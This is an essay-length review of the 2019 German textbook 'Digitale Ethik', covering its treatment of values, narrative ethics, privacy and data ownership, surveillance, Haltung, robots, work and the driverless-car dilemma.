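# "Digitale Ethik. Leben in vernetzten Welten" (Reclam, 2019), edited by Petra Grimm, Tobias Keber and Oliver Zöllner

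## How the book came about and what it means by digital ethics

*Digitale Ethik. Leben in vernetzten Welten* ("Digital Ethics: Life in Networked Worlds") is a German introduction to the moral questions that digital technology raises in ordinary life. Reclam, a publisher whose small, cheap paperbacks most German pupils come across at school, released it in 2019 in its series Kompaktwissen XL ("Compact Knowledge XL"). It has 14 chapters and about 250 pages. The editors, Petra Grimm, Tobias Keber and Oliver Zöllner (2019), intended it for older school pupils, undergraduates in philosophy and other subjects, and curious general readers. The format suits a classroom, with stories and case studies to introduce problems, info boxes and a glossary to give beginners background facts, and questions for reflection at the end of each chapter. The table of contents, pages 17 to 22 and two short abstracts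 are free to read online, and a later handbook quotes one sentence from page 11.

The book opens with a chapter on digital ethics, followed by three on privacy, data protection law and surveillance. Two more cover the pressure to be always online and the habit of measuring and staging oneself. Later chapters cover fake news, cyberbullying and video games, then artificial intelligence, robots, work and automated driving. Zöllner wrote the last chapter, on *Haltung*, a settled disposition towards the world.

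### The institute and the name of the field

The three editors ran the Institut für Digitale Ethik (IDE), a research institute at Stuttgart Media University (Hochschule der Medien). It was founded in 2013, according to Grimm, Trost and Zöllner (2024) in *Digitale Ethik*, a scholarly handbook with the same main title as the paperback. *Vorgestellt* (2014), a notice in the media economics journal MedienWirtschaft, reports that the institute officially began work in January 2014 and was the first of its kind in the German-speaking countries. Grimm was a media scholar and the university's ethics officer, Keber a media lawyer, and Zöllner a communication researcher. All three taught on the same degree programme in media economics. They came to ethics from neighbouring subjects, which may explain the emphasis on stories and everyday cases in the opening chapter.

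The 2014 notice lists the tasks of the new field: unequal access to digital media, new business models in journalism, data protection, surveillance, trolling and cyberbullying, harmful content, electronic waste, and conflicts between cultures online. Several of these topics have chapters in the 2019 book. The list does not include artificial intelligence, robots, automated driving or the future of work, which take up four of the book's fourteen chapters. The institute had started from media ethics, during months of heavy press coverage of data collection by the American and British intelligence services. By 2019 its directors were also writing about machines that act with little or no human help.

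The book was well timed. In his introduction to *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* by Brink, Grimm and colleagues (2024), Keber suggests that the fashion for ethics in technology policy may have peaked in 2019, when a large consultancy named digital ethics among its ten top technology trends. He adds that nobody had first distinguished the field from data ethics, algorithm ethics, robot ethics or AI ethics. Also in 2019, Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business published a book with the same main title, *Digitale Ethik. Ein Wertesystem für das 21. Jahrhundert* ("A Value System for the 21st Century"). Her criticism of lists of values is a useful test of the Stuttgart approach.

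Rafael Capurro, a philosopher who had taught at the Stuttgart university and sat on the institute's advisory board, wrote the preface to the 2024 handbook. In it he traces the questions of digital ethics, which predate the name, to Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, who both worked in computing and criticized it. Capurro published an article in 1988 on information ethics, a field rooted in library science, and Grimm and colleagues call him its founding father in the German-speaking world. He first heard the phrase "digital ethics" in 2009, when the Academy of Korean Studies asked him for a paper under that title. The handbook's editors describe digital ethics as a synthesis of information ethics and media ethics, which was already an established discipline. They say they kept the name for pragmatic reasons, because it had caught on most widely. In an earlier essay, Grimm (2018, *Grundlagen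 für eine digitale Wertekultur*) placed digital ethics where media ethics, information ethics and the ethics of technology meet. The boundaries between these fields have stayed loose, but exactly where they lie matters little.

### Applied ethics from several sides

General ethics looks for principles of good action, such as Kant's categorical imperative. According to Initiative D21, a German network for the digital society, applied ethics applies principles and norms to the problem cases of one field. Medical ethicists, for example, ask whether assisted dying is permissible. Grimm counts digital ethics as a *Bereichsethik*, the German term for the ethics of a single field. On page 11 of the book, the editors define digital ethics as the search for "appropriate and legitimate attitudes and ways of acting" in living environments that are becoming more and more digital.

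In her 2018 essay, Grimm narrows this broad field to some specific tasks. Digital ethicists should diagnose what digitalisation does to individuals and society, work out consistent reasons for moral action and for norms, and help people find their way when a new technology creates a conflict of values. Throughout, they ask what is desirable and for whom, whereas an engineer might ask what is technically possible. The Institut für Digitale Ethik argues in its flyer that digital ethics is needed because technical knowledge of media is not enough to deal with cyberbullying, hate speech and big data.

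In the 2024 handbook, Grimm and colleagues add a distinction that helps in reading the earlier book. Ethics *in* the digital world concerns the conduct of individuals, such as someone who feels dependent on a smartphone, while ethics *of* the digital world concerns the people who design the systems, own them or make political decisions about them. A reader who considers only the first will ask the smartphone user for more self-control but overlook the manufacturer's responsibility.

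Chapter 1 approaches digital life from several ethical perspectives, including virtue ethics. In *Was ist Digitale Ethik und wozu brauchen wir sie?*, the slides of a later talk, Grimm presents the three standard theories and adds the capability approach. In duty-based, or deontological, ethics, some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than how much good they produce. Consequentialists judge an act by its results; for classical utilitarians, the right act is the one that brings the most total well-being to everyone it affects. Virtue ethics focuses on the person and the character traits that make for a good life and good conduct. The capability approach, which Martha Nussbaum helped develop, focuses on what people are actually able to do and be.

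One-sentence definitions like this hide disagreement about what deontology means. Micha Werner, who wrote the handbook's chapter on deontology, cites a count of at least ten uses of the word. Critics tend to use it for the view that certain acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. Defenders more often mean any theory that does not reduce the right to maximising some non-moral good, which is a much broader and less rigid group of theories. A pupil who learns only the critics' definition will find deontology easy to refute.

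*Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2021) shows how utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics work side by side more concretely than most introductions, because it turns each into a question for product designers. The utilitarian question is which human, social or economic values the system affects, for good or ill. The virtue ethics question is how the technology will affect people's character in the long run. The duty-based question is which of their own maxims the designers see at stake and consider so important that they want society to keep them. For a voice assistant in a child's bedroom, designers answering the first question would list convenience and a loss of privacy. In answer to the second, they might add that the child gets used to giving orders.

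The editors acknowledge critics' complaint that virtue ethics often leaves unclear what exactly virtues are and what tangible result all the reflection yields, and they concede that some vagueness is unavoidable within this perspective. They respond by combining it with other perspectives, arguing that digital ethicists can give a nuanced and comprehensive analysis because they look at the same phenomenon from such different sides. The chapter also compares our thinking to our devices, since neither comes with perfect factory settings and we have to develop and update both.

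Combining perspectives makes people notice more, but it does not tell them what to do when the perspectives disagree. One of Werner's examples is whether a lender's algorithm may use data about an applicant's gender. If the data made the forecasts better and credit cheaper on average, a consequentialist would have a reason to allow their use, while someone who thinks that each applicant has a claim to equal treatment would have a reason to forbid it. Looking from both sides does not settle the question. This would be a serious gap in a theory of ethics, but it is more forgivable in a book for beginners, since pupils have to see that there is a conflict before there is any point in resolving it.

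### Values, and whether they vary

Much of the rest of the chapter relies on the concept of values. The editors define values as ideas or ideals that indicate which actions and attitudes are desirable for living together well. In their account, values guide what we do, influence how we perceive and construct reality, and motivate us. Grimm had used nearly the same passage a year earlier and cited its sources, which are works of sociology and psychology from the 1970s. The three functions are therefore claims about how values operate in people's minds, and they apply to bad values as much as to good ones. The purity of the nation, for example, can guide, influence and motivate a man who prizes it. Only the part of the definition about living together well distinguishes good values from bad ones.

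On moral values, the editors quote the media ethicist Rüdiger Funiok, who understands them as convictions, attitudes and good habits (virtues). His examples come from the internet: prudent restraint in posting personal data, respect for other people's copyright, and honesty about what data one has stored. The examples are good but do not quite fit the definition a few lines above, because a person can admire an ideal without ever living up to it, whereas a habit is something the person already has. Spiekermann (2024) distinguishes values from virtues in *Digitale Ethik und die Künstliche Intelligenz*. The distinction seems useful, if only because a company can state values on its website without having the corresponding virtues.

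*Digitale Ethik* claims that values and their importance vary with culture, period and social milieu. It also claims that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, laid down generally valid values by consensus. These claims are in tension, and it is not obvious that both can be true.

The two claims are compatible if the first describes what people value and the second what they ought to value. A sociologist may report that one society cares less about privacy than another without denying that members of both have a right to it. The German verb *gelten* blurs this difference because it can mean either that a value is in force somewhere or that it is valid. The word "consensus" raises a harder problem. If the agreement of 1948 is what makes these values valid, they became valid only then and could stop being valid if the agreement ended, so the second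 claim would also just describe what people value. If they were valid before anyone voted, the declaration only records them, and their validity needs another justification.

At this point in her 2018 essay, Grimm writes that, from the standpoint of value ethics, some basic values hold across history and aim at the morally good. Value ethics is the school of Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann, who held that values already exist and we discover them. The doctrine is open to doubt, but it connects the two claims. The 2019 version omits the sentence, possibly because the editors did not want to burden school readers with it, and leaves the two claims unconnected.

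Capurro offers a more modest solution in his preface to the handbook. He writes that norms and values do not exist in some heaven beyond the senses, and that people have to reflect on them and apply them in context, especially once they have been codified. On this view, the declaration establishes which values nobody may disregard, while cultures continue to differ over what those values require in a given case. This is probably the most charitable reading of the chapter, but it still leaves open why nobody may disregard those values.

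### What stories can do

The Stuttgart approach differs most from an ordinary textbook in its use of narrative ethics. Stories are one way to give values a context. The editors write that people are narrative beings who remember in stories and build their biographies, and so their identities, out of them. Stories also pass on morality and immorality. The American philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Richard Rorty worked out early versions of narrative ethics, and in Germany the theologian Dietmar Mieth shaped the term within Christian moral theory.

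The editors see two analytical tasks for narrative ethics. The first is to analyze a story using narratology, the study of how stories work, to establish what world it constructs and which values and norms prevail there. An analyst looks at whose perspective the story follows, how the plot unfolds, and which values it presents favorably. The second is to ask what ethical meanings the story carries and how they relate to questions that society faces.

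Grimm had carried out both tasks in 2018 on two stories that people tell about digitalisation. She names the first after Hermes, the god of merchants. It describes a race in which whoever fails to digitalise will fall behind other countries. For the first task, Grimm identifies the values this story favours, which are performance, efficiency and whatever one can count. For the second, she follows these values out of business and into schools and universities, where a fixation on key figures and grades has pushed aside whatever nobody can measure. She names the other story after Pandora, and in it digitalisation is a threat that brings overload, dependence and lost jobs. Grimm is dissatisfied with both stories because the race has no stated purpose and the people who tell the Pandora story often end in resignation.

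Narrative ethicists can go beyond analysis and write their own stories, future scenarios or dilemmas to sharpen a conflict that nobody had thought of or that was hard to see. In an example from Grimm's essay, Max comes down to breakfast, and his health app has already sent his coffee machine a blood pressure reading that is too high. The machine could dispense only decaffeinated coffee, or it could show him the reading and let him choose. Grimm calls the first design paternalism and the second partnership. Nothing terrible happens to Max either way, but the story shows the loss of a small freedom, which is easy to miss in a product description.

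The editors think the narrative method suits digital ethics particularly well because big data and artificial intelligence are abstract and hard to grasp. Stories appeal to the emotions and draw on everyday experience, so they can motivate readers who would never read a treatise. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, the editors define ethics as the theory that reflects on morality. They say narratives can be a means of that reflection but cannot themselves be the theory.

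The limit matters because a story can influence readers as well as reveal things to them. Grimm offers her own narrative as an alternative to Hermes and Pandora. In it, Prometheus steals fire from the gods, and she invites her readers to see themselves as his descendants and to resist Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the "data rulers". The picture is stirring, but a gifted publicist could make Hermes equally stirring. Whether one should resist these companies, and how, depends on facts and reasons that the myth does not contain.

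### Spiekermann's objection to lists

In her 2019 book, Spiekermann gave one passage the heading "Listendenken ist kein ethisches Denken" (thinking in lists is not ethical thinking). Two years later, she argued the point at length in her article on engineering. By then, companies, governments and associations had drawn up many lists of values. She cites a review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 such lists for artificial intelligence and found that the most common entries were transparency, fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Spiekermann calls these five values hygiene factors and would like every engineer to learn them. But she objects that such lists are too short and, worse, that they steer attention, because someone who has just read a list looks for what is on it.

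The argument rests on two replies from voice assistants. In 2017, when a user told the American version of Amazon's Alexa "I am sad", it replied that it wished it had arms to give a hug. The Russian assistant from Yandex replied that nobody had ever said life was about having fun. Neither reply violates the usual lists of ethical principles. But they reflect different views of whether a machine should comfort people or toughen them up, and children may grow up with one or the other.

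In the second case, a classroom exercise, students in Vienna considered a system that would track customers' locations inside a large fashion store for older people. One group worked with a list of values and concluded that privacy was the main ethical issue. Another group had no list, went to the store and talked to the customers, who had trouble finding goods and staff in the sprawling, overfilled shop. For these customers, the core value of such a system was help, and privacy became secondary once they got real help in return for their data. This anecdote about two student groups proves little about lists in general, but the mechanism it illustrates is plausible enough.

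Spiekermann objects to starting from a list, but she relies on one as a final check. In her method, the designers first gather values without a list. When they later rank these values, they have to check the result against the law, human rights and the company's own principles. She says that in the fashion store, this check would move privacy back above help.

The same objection could apply to the Stuttgart editors, who also point to a canonical document, the declaration of 1948, and whose institute publishes a handout listing "Ten Commandments of Digital Ethics". Chapter 1 offers an answer. The editors write that values on their own remain abstract, but that people can experience them in a story, because an example makes their meaning concrete and ties them to a situation. A narrator may name the values outright or let readers infer them from the plot, as in the chapter's story of a driverless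 car that must hit one of two people. Keber's remarks in 2024 suggest that lawyers need such help too. He observes that the European rule on building data protection into technology is so abstract that companies still did not know how to apply it four years after it took effect.

This answers half of the objection. A story makes values less abstract, and anyone who has read about Max and his coffee is unlikely to think of autonomy as just an entry on a list. But it does less to solve the problem of selection, because an invented story contains only the values its author thought of and can direct attention as firmly as a list does. The second group of students found out about help by asking. In another of Spiekermann's cases, a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 positive values it might promote, far more than one story could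 contain.

The narrative approach can close the gap if the stories come from the people concerned. Its first two tasks involve analysing existing stories, which can include a customer's account of an afternoon in a confusing shop as well as a novel or a film. Grimm went in this direction in 2021, when she published a book with Michael Müller and Kai Erik Trost on the values, fears and hopes in people's everyday stories about digitalisation.

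## Privacy, self-determination and the good life

In the everyday stories that Grimm, Müller and Trost collected for their 2021 book, people described digitalisation as a blessing at work and a curse in private life. They liked its efficiency at work but complained of losing honesty, reliability and privacy at home, as Grimm reports in the 2024 volume by Brink and colleagues. Chapters 2 to 6 of *Digitale Ethik* deal largely with digitalisation in private life.

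### What privacy is and who can protect it

The modern debate about privacy began in 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis objected to newspapers publishing details of people's private lives and defended a "right to be let alone". In *Ende der Privatheit?*, Grimm and Krah (2016) follow the debate from there through talk shows and *Big Brother* to social media, where anyone can publish and companies can record what everyone does.

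In her 2001 book *Der Wert des Privaten*, the philosopher Beate Rössler defines privacy as a person's control over access to information about her, to her decisions and to her home. By this definition, someone who confides in a friend gives up no privacy, because she chose who would know. Being let alone is a crude standard for privacy, since most people want company. Julia Maria Mönig applies Rössler's three dimensions to the Covid-19 pandemic in Graduiertenkolleg Privatheit's *Magazin 16* (2021), and Grimm divides privacy similarly in her slides, into spaces, actions, decisions and information.

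Grimm explains why people need privacy using four functions described by the American scholar Alan Westin. Privacy protects people from manipulation and exposure, lets them relax without having to meet others' expectations, gives them time to make sense of their day, and allows them to choose what they tell to whom.

A connected toy, one of Grimm's examples, can interfere with all of this. A doll might record a child's questions, send them to the manufacturer and play back an answer. The microphone gives strangers access to her room, the recordings give them information about her, and the answers may influence what she wants for her birthday. She might tell the doll a secret without knowing that the manufacturer receives it too. Her parents may also be listening in if they can play the recordings on an app.

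Children can hardly protect their own privacy. Grimm and Krah cite interviews in which a ten-year-old girl underestimated the risk of giving her age and full name, thinking she was safe as long as she withheld her address. A nine-year-old girl feared the wrong risk, that burglars would come to the house if she entered a prize draw.

Adults, too, often say privacy is important but do not act accordingly, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2013 survey on apps, 51 per cent of respondents were unwilling to give up Facebook or WhatsApp for the sake of data protection. Some people do not know how to protect themselves, and others struggle with the settings. Grimm and Krah also see a conflict of values, since privacy competes with recognition and contact. They describe students who felt that writing their address on an attendance list violated their rights but saw no problem with disclosing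 the same sort of information on Facebook.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Keber (2015), in *10 Gedanken zu Privatheit und Datenschutz in der digitalen Gesellschaft*, describes another Max, the hero of a student film, who suffers the consequences of being careless with his data. Keber points out that Max did only what an average citizen does, since even a smartphone's alarm clock creates a log file. In Brink and colleagues, Grimm concludes that people can protect their privacy consistently only if they do without the digital infrastructure, have the expertise to get around it, or live under different rules. Only the last is realistic for most people.

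Supporters of the "post-privacy" movement would rather give up trying to protect privacy, because they believe national laws cannot control a global network. Grimm and Krah reply that people have announced the end of privacy many times, usually when a new medium appeared. People still want privacy. The data protection authority in North Rhine-Westphalia received over 18,000 submissions in 2025, almost 45 per cent more than the year before, according to heise online's interview with Keber, *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*.

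### Why data protection is not about data

Two section titles in chapter 3 are theses: "Es geht gar nicht um Daten!" ("It is not about data at all!") and "Dateneigentum dient nicht dem Datenschutz" ("Data ownership does not serve data protection"). The title of Keber's interview summarises a defence of the first. Data protection law protects people, often from organisations that have obtained their data legally, although the German word *Datenschutz*, like its English equivalent, suggests protecting files from thieves.

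Those organisations can use data to decide what to offer someone. Grimm and Krah mention an American travel company that showed Apple users higher prices than Windows users. People can also be at a disadvantage when organisations have little data about them. Grimm cites a credit agency in Baden-Württemberg that recommended low credit limits for people and firms it knew little about. If this became normal practice, people would be worse off for protecting their privacy.

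Stefan Brink and Clarissa Henning start from the right to informational self-determination, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in its census judgment of 1983. This is a person's right to decide who knows what about them, when and for what purpose. It covers even trivial data, because a company that combines enough of it can learn something important about a person. For example, three years of shopping receipts may reveal an illness.

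### The dispute over ownership

The best case for letting people own the data about them starts from an apparent injustice. People generate valuable data by driving, shopping and searching, and companies keep the proceeds. Data protection lets people refuse the use of their data but gives them no share of the proceeds. In *Repräsentatives Dateneigentum*, a study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Fezer (2018) presents ownership as a civil right that would converge with data protection. In a lecture two years earlier, Fezer had described it as a new kind of intellectual property in the information that people's behaviour generates.

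Ownership might also make people freer. Hofmann, Raue and Zech write in *Eigentum in der digitalen Gesellschaft* that property gives owners room to act freely in economic matters. Grimm and Krah cite the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, who assumes that users do not object to commercial use of their data as such, and calls for transparency and a fair market in personal data. Someone who owned their data could perhaps bargain from a stronger position than someone who can only click "accept".

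Copyright covers songs, even though any number of people can sing the same song. This weakens a common objection to property in data, which is that data differ from physical things. Property in physical things settles who may use something that people cannot all use at once. Brink and Henning point out that a person who sells data still has them and can sell them again.

It is harder to say what a person would own. Thouvenin (2017), in *Wem gehören meine Daten*, argues that nobody can permanently separate personal from other data, so ownership would have to cover all data or none. If two children talk to the doll, each child and the manufacturer could claim the recording. Hoeren (2020) adds that data protection law grants only defensive rights against the collection and use of data, which makes it a poor foundation for a right that would hold against everyone.

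The rules on consent best support the section title. Hansen (2018), in *Datenschutz durch Dateneigentum?*, stresses that consent must be informed, voluntary and open to withdrawal. Someone who consents to the use of her data can later change her mind, unlike someone who has sold a bicycle. If owners could sell their data permanently, they would lose this protection. If they could only grant permission and cancel it at any time, ownership would differ little from consent in return for payment.

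Payment could also make consent less free. Hansen quotes Europe's data protection authorities, who accept consent only where people have a genuine choice and need not fear serious disadvantages if they refuse. People short of money would be the least free to refuse because they would have the most reason to sell, yet they are among those Keber wants the law to protect. Ownership might distribute the profits more fairly, but the title is right that it would not be a substitute for data protection.

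### Surveillance and the pressure to be reachable

Surveillance can do harm even if nobody misuses the data. In the census judgment, the court reasoned that people who are unsure whether someone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. Grimm and Krah fear that such people would keep their opinions to themselves or avoid political critics, which would damage a democracy. This prediction about behaviour needs evidence, but the mechanism is easy to recognise.

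Chapter 4 is about surveillance for security and for consumption. Brink and Henning see a difficulty with the appeal to security, because the desire for it may grow along with the means of control. A parent who can follow a child's phone on a map may start to worry whenever the dot stops moving, even though earlier parents managed without the map.

The title of chapter 5 refers to the "zwangloser Zwang" (roughly, "unforced compulsion") of being always on. The phrase echoes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used it for the force of the better argument. Nobody orders people to answer a message within a minute, and there is often no good argument for doing so. Grimm uses the term *Sofortismus* ("instantism") for the expectation that every wish and message will get an immediate response. She notes that WhatsApp put the people in the 2021 study under pressure to react.

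On Brink and Henning's account of self-determination, a decision is not authentic if the person might have chosen differently had she fully known what happens to her data. This test works well for hidden tracking but less well for a group chat, where someone may know exactly how much time and peace of mind she is losing and still reply at midnight because her friends expect it. Van den Hoven's idea of moral autonomy fits this case better. He holds that people should be able to decide how they define and present themselves morally, free of pressure from other people's norms.

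Grimm and Krah hypothesize that the right to be let alone has given way to a fear of being left alone. If they are right, better information will not be enough. A teenager who leaves the chat on her own loses her friends' company, but the whole class could agree to stop at nine o'clock without anyone losing much.

### Does everyone make their own happiness?

Chapter 6 is about people who measure and stage themselves in the hope of becoming happy. "Happiness" can mean a pleasant feeling or a life that goes well as a whole. Grimm connects virtue ethics with the second meaning, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia*. A fitness tracker can count steps and hours of sleep, which may help someone who wants to sleep better, but it cannot measure whether her friendships are good or her work is worth doing.

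In Brink and colleagues, Grimm takes up the sociologist Stefan Selke's warning that people who log their lives to find meaning may let the technology determine what counts as a good life, and may constantly compare themselves with others. She cites several studies in which people who spent longer on social media felt less satisfied. This link does not by itself show the cause, since unhappy people may also spend more time online. Grimm considers comparison part of being human and does not advise readers to stop. She would rather they resisted the demand to prove at every moment that they are special.

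The section title "Ist jeder seines Glückes Schmied?" ("Is everyone the smith of their own happiness?") turns a German proverb into a question. Grimm's 2024 account implies that the answer is "only in part". She follows Aristotle in holding that the state has to make the common pursuit of a good life possible, and adds that people can be capable only if someone has enabled them. People need resilience (the ability to set limits and weigh their own wishes against outside demands), but they also need products whose designers do not work against them. She cites the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, who told the US Senate that the company knew it was leading young users to content about anorexia. It would be cruel to blame a sick girl in that position for her own unhappiness.

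### Haltung and the five processes

Zöllner's closing chapter, *Haltung im digitalen Zeitalter*, introduces *Haltung* as a translation of the Greek *hexis*. In Aristotle's ethics, a hexis is a lasting state of character that people acquire by practice. A person has the hexis of honesty when she tells the truth reliably and for the right reasons, not when she does so once because lying would be awkward. *Haltung* is therefore more than an opinion. In everyday German the word can also mean posture, which is likewise something a person keeps up.

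Zöllner places digital life within five partly overlapping processes of modernisation, each calling for suitable virtues. Globalisation connects people with strangers whom their choices affect. Economisation applies market standards to other areas, such as school or friendship. Digitalisation turns more and more of life into data, and mediatisation makes people depend on media to deal with one another. Alienation is the loss of a living connection to the world, to other people or to oneself. It fits awkwardly in the list because it is bad by definition, while the other four also bring benefits. It may be better to treat it as a possible effect of the others.

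Grimm illustrates the reasoning this requires by asking whether people used to instant delivery should value patience and leisure more highly again. Zöllner's examples include Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic, and Hunter S. Thompson, the American reporter known for his excesses. This unusual pairing may be useful for pupils who suspect that virtue just means good behaviour.

He also discusses Alphabet, Google's parent company, which ended its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of Google employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google removed this exclusion in February 2025.

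Google's reversal makes the example more instructive than it was in 2019. A hexis is supposed to last when circumstances change, and by that standard Google had a policy rather than a *Haltung*, though some of the employees who protested may well have had one. They ended Google's part in one contract but could not bind its later managers.

### Who should carry the burden?

This raises the objection that the whole approach, an ethics of personal disposition, may ask individuals to do what laws and companies should do. Privacy activists disagree about this too. According to *Privatsphäre als neues digitales Menschenrecht*, some want to train users to act wisely online, while others think this is not enough and demand binding rules for everyone who processes data. In her slides, Grimm calls *Haltung* the "DNA" of digital competence, which seems to place her in the first group.

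In 2024, however, she warns against overburdening users, whose responsibility is limited because the platforms set the rules. She notes that calls for "more media literacy" often come from the internet companies themselves. She wants companies to design products around values, and the state to regulate data and enforce the law, before anyone trains users. Users can still contribute, for example by choosing the messenger Signal or the browser Firefox.

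The book's discussion of law supports this order. Chapter 3 has a section called "Schritte, die nicht jeder gehen kann" ("Steps that not everyone can take"). European data protection law places its main duties on those who process data, who, as Brink and Henning explain, have to tell people what they collect and should choose settings that protect privacy from the start. People can demand access to their data and claim damages. The manufacturer of the doll would have to collect as little data as possible even if no parent read the terms of use.

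An article in the magazine of the Graduiertenkolleg Privatheit, a research group in Passau, argues that data protection law barely addresses the concentration of informational power because it looks at one processing step and one affected person at a time. Better laws require people to press for them, so Grimm and Krah include an understanding of power in their list of privacy skills and want citizens to be willing to influence politicians.

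This is the best answer to the objection, but it changes whom the ethics of *Haltung* is mainly for. Zöllner's virtues matter more in the engineer who designs the doll and the official who inspects it than in the child who plays with it.

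## Artificial intelligence, robots and automated driving

Engineers carry even more responsibility when their product acts without a human operator. Chapters 10 to 13 of *Digitale Ethik* deal with such products and their effects on work and traffic. The book presents algorithms through things readers can picture, such as a film robot or a car, and none of its fourteen chapters is about algorithms as such. This fits the editors' view that AI is hard to grasp in the abstract.

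Chapter 10 is about what artificial intelligence means for human autonomy. Its sections cover what AI is, whether machines are intelligent, how films distinguish humans from machines, and how autonomous machines relate to human autonomy. The last section covers ethical challenges.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The heading "Autonome Maschinen vs. die Autonomie des Menschen" ("Autonomous machines vs. human autonomy") contrasts two different kinds of autonomy. A machine is autonomous if it operates without human intervention, as a robot lawnmower does, whereas human autonomy is the ability to decide for oneself, for one's own reasons. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, connects human autonomy with reason and inner freedom, and sees a tension in the phrase "autonomous systems".

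Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) writes in *Autonomie* that human autonomy involves stepping back from what one thinks or does, judging whether it is right or worthwhile, and then changing it or carrying on. Merely reacting to what one finds, even in oneself, is not enough. A thermostat reacts to the cold, whereas someone who feels cold can ask whether she wants to heat the room at all.

A machine can therefore gain autonomy without a person losing any. A blind woman has more control over her life if a driverless car can take her to work. Conflicts arise from particular designs. *Designing a Guardian Angel*, by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, including Petra Grimm and engineers from Bosch, considers a car that can override a person who is driving it manually when it detects an imminent accident that it could avoid. Most drivers would probably be grateful afterwards, and an intervention they would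 have wanted seems to take away little of their autonomy. The loss is more serious if the car is mistaken and the driver cannot overrule it.

Storytellers often combine the two meanings. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose humanlike machines do dull factory work, rebel against their conditions and destroy humanity. Chapter 11 of the book is called "Nummer 5 lebt!" after the German title of the 1986 comedy *Short Circuit*, in which a military robot comes to life. In both stories, machines that could already work alone acquire a will of their own. This can mislead pupils about the devices around them, because a machine can do harm without having a will.

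### Robots and work

Chapter 11 is about robots for war, care and sex, and its last section describes the relationship between humans and machines as "complicated". *Mensch – Maschine* (Grimm and Zöllner, 2018) had already collected essays on these robots and on whether machines could become moral agents. *KoFFI-Code* (Grimm and Mönig, 2020), a set of guidelines for automated driving, mentions the fear that people who treat robots as slaves may come to treat other people the same way. It compares this fear with Kant's argument that cruelty to animals makes us brutal towards humans. The argument is about the user's habits, so it would apply whether or not machines can be moral agents, and even to a sex robot that feels nothing. By the same reasoning, people might also practise kindness on a machine.

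Chapter 12, on work, separates myths from truths, examines whether the value of work is still up to date, and looks for a model of good work in a digital society. The hope that machines will free people from toil is ancient. In *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt*, Grimm, Trost and Zöllner trace it to Aristotle, who imagined shuttles that would weave on command, so that master builders would need no assistants and masters no slaves. They add that digital technology has not yet brought this freedom, and cite the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared in 1980 that the worker in an automated plant would become an attendant waiting on the machines (*Warter*) and no longer their guardian (*Wärter*). A good model of work would therefore have to cover what people still decide, as well as their pay and hours.

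### The model and the Nobel laureate

Grimm, Keber and Zöllner tell a story about a driverless car in chapter 1, well before chapter 13. On a Monday in spring 2025, the car is driving through a city centre, past a row of parked cars. A young, stylish woman on her way to a modelling casting throws open her car door and gets out quickly. Opposite her, an older man, a Nobel laureate lost in thought, is about to cross the street. The driverless car's brakes fail, and it can either swerve and hit the laureate or stay on course and run over the model. The following day, a pedestrian who saw everything describes the outcome in a YouTube video.

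Nobody in the story mentions values, but the editors read the model as embodying youth and beauty and the laureate as representing science. Health and life are also at stake. Responsibility appears only through its absence, because whoever is responsible for the consequences is not on the street when they occur. The car acts, but it cannot take responsibility because it is a thing and not a thinking human being. The editors write that if anyone is responsible, it is the programmer or the company that commissioned the vehicle.

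Grimm and Mönig give a reason to look to these people. They point out that humans program a car's response to such borderline cases in advance, rather than reacting spontaneously in a moment of shock. A team with months to think lacks the excuse of a driver who swerves in panic. The editors' "if anyone" is still sensible, because brakes can fail without anyone having been careless.

The editors hold that nobody can justify a decision about who lives and who dies beyond doubt, either ethically or legally, as long as every human being has an individual right to life. This is a good argument against choosing by who the people are. If the model and the laureate have the same right to life, neither her youth nor his prize can count in the decision. But the car will do something in any case, and the equal right to life does not make all rules that ignore who the people are equally good. Its makers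 can still choose, for example, between programming it to stay in its lane and programming it to head for whichever person it is likely to injure less badly.

Letting people stand for values is also risky, because someone who has learned that the laureate represents science and the model beauty may ask which is worth more and end up ranking the two people after all. The roles follow gender stereotypes, so a teacher could make the woman the laureate and the man the model, then see whether the class changes its mind.

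### The trolley problem, the Moral Machine and German law

The story adapts the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. Knoepffler, an ethicist in Jena, gives a version in lecture slides from 2021. Five men working on a railway line cannot hear a warning about an approaching train over the noise of their machines. Someone could switch the points and save them, but the train would then run over a drunk man staggering along the other track. The question is whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five.

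The editors' story involves a choice between two people's lives, so a utilitarian cannot decide by counting lives and would have to compare how long each person might still live or what each might still do for others. The question is therefore whether some people are worth more than others, whereas in the classic trolley problem it is whether the number of lives matters. Both cases involve the difference between letting a vehicle continue and steering it into someone else.

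The editors refer readers to the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website launched in 2016, where they can play through such decisions. A visitor judges 13 scenes in which a driverless car with failed brakes must stay on course or swerve. The scenes vary the number of victims, as in the trolley problem, but also their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are crossing legally, and whether they are people or pets. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature*, based on almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status. The preferences for youth and status would conflict in the choice between the model and the laureate, since the model is younger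 and the laureate has higher status. The participants had chosen to take part, and many were young men, so the results are poor evidence of what people in general think. They also don't establish what a carmaker is permitted to do.

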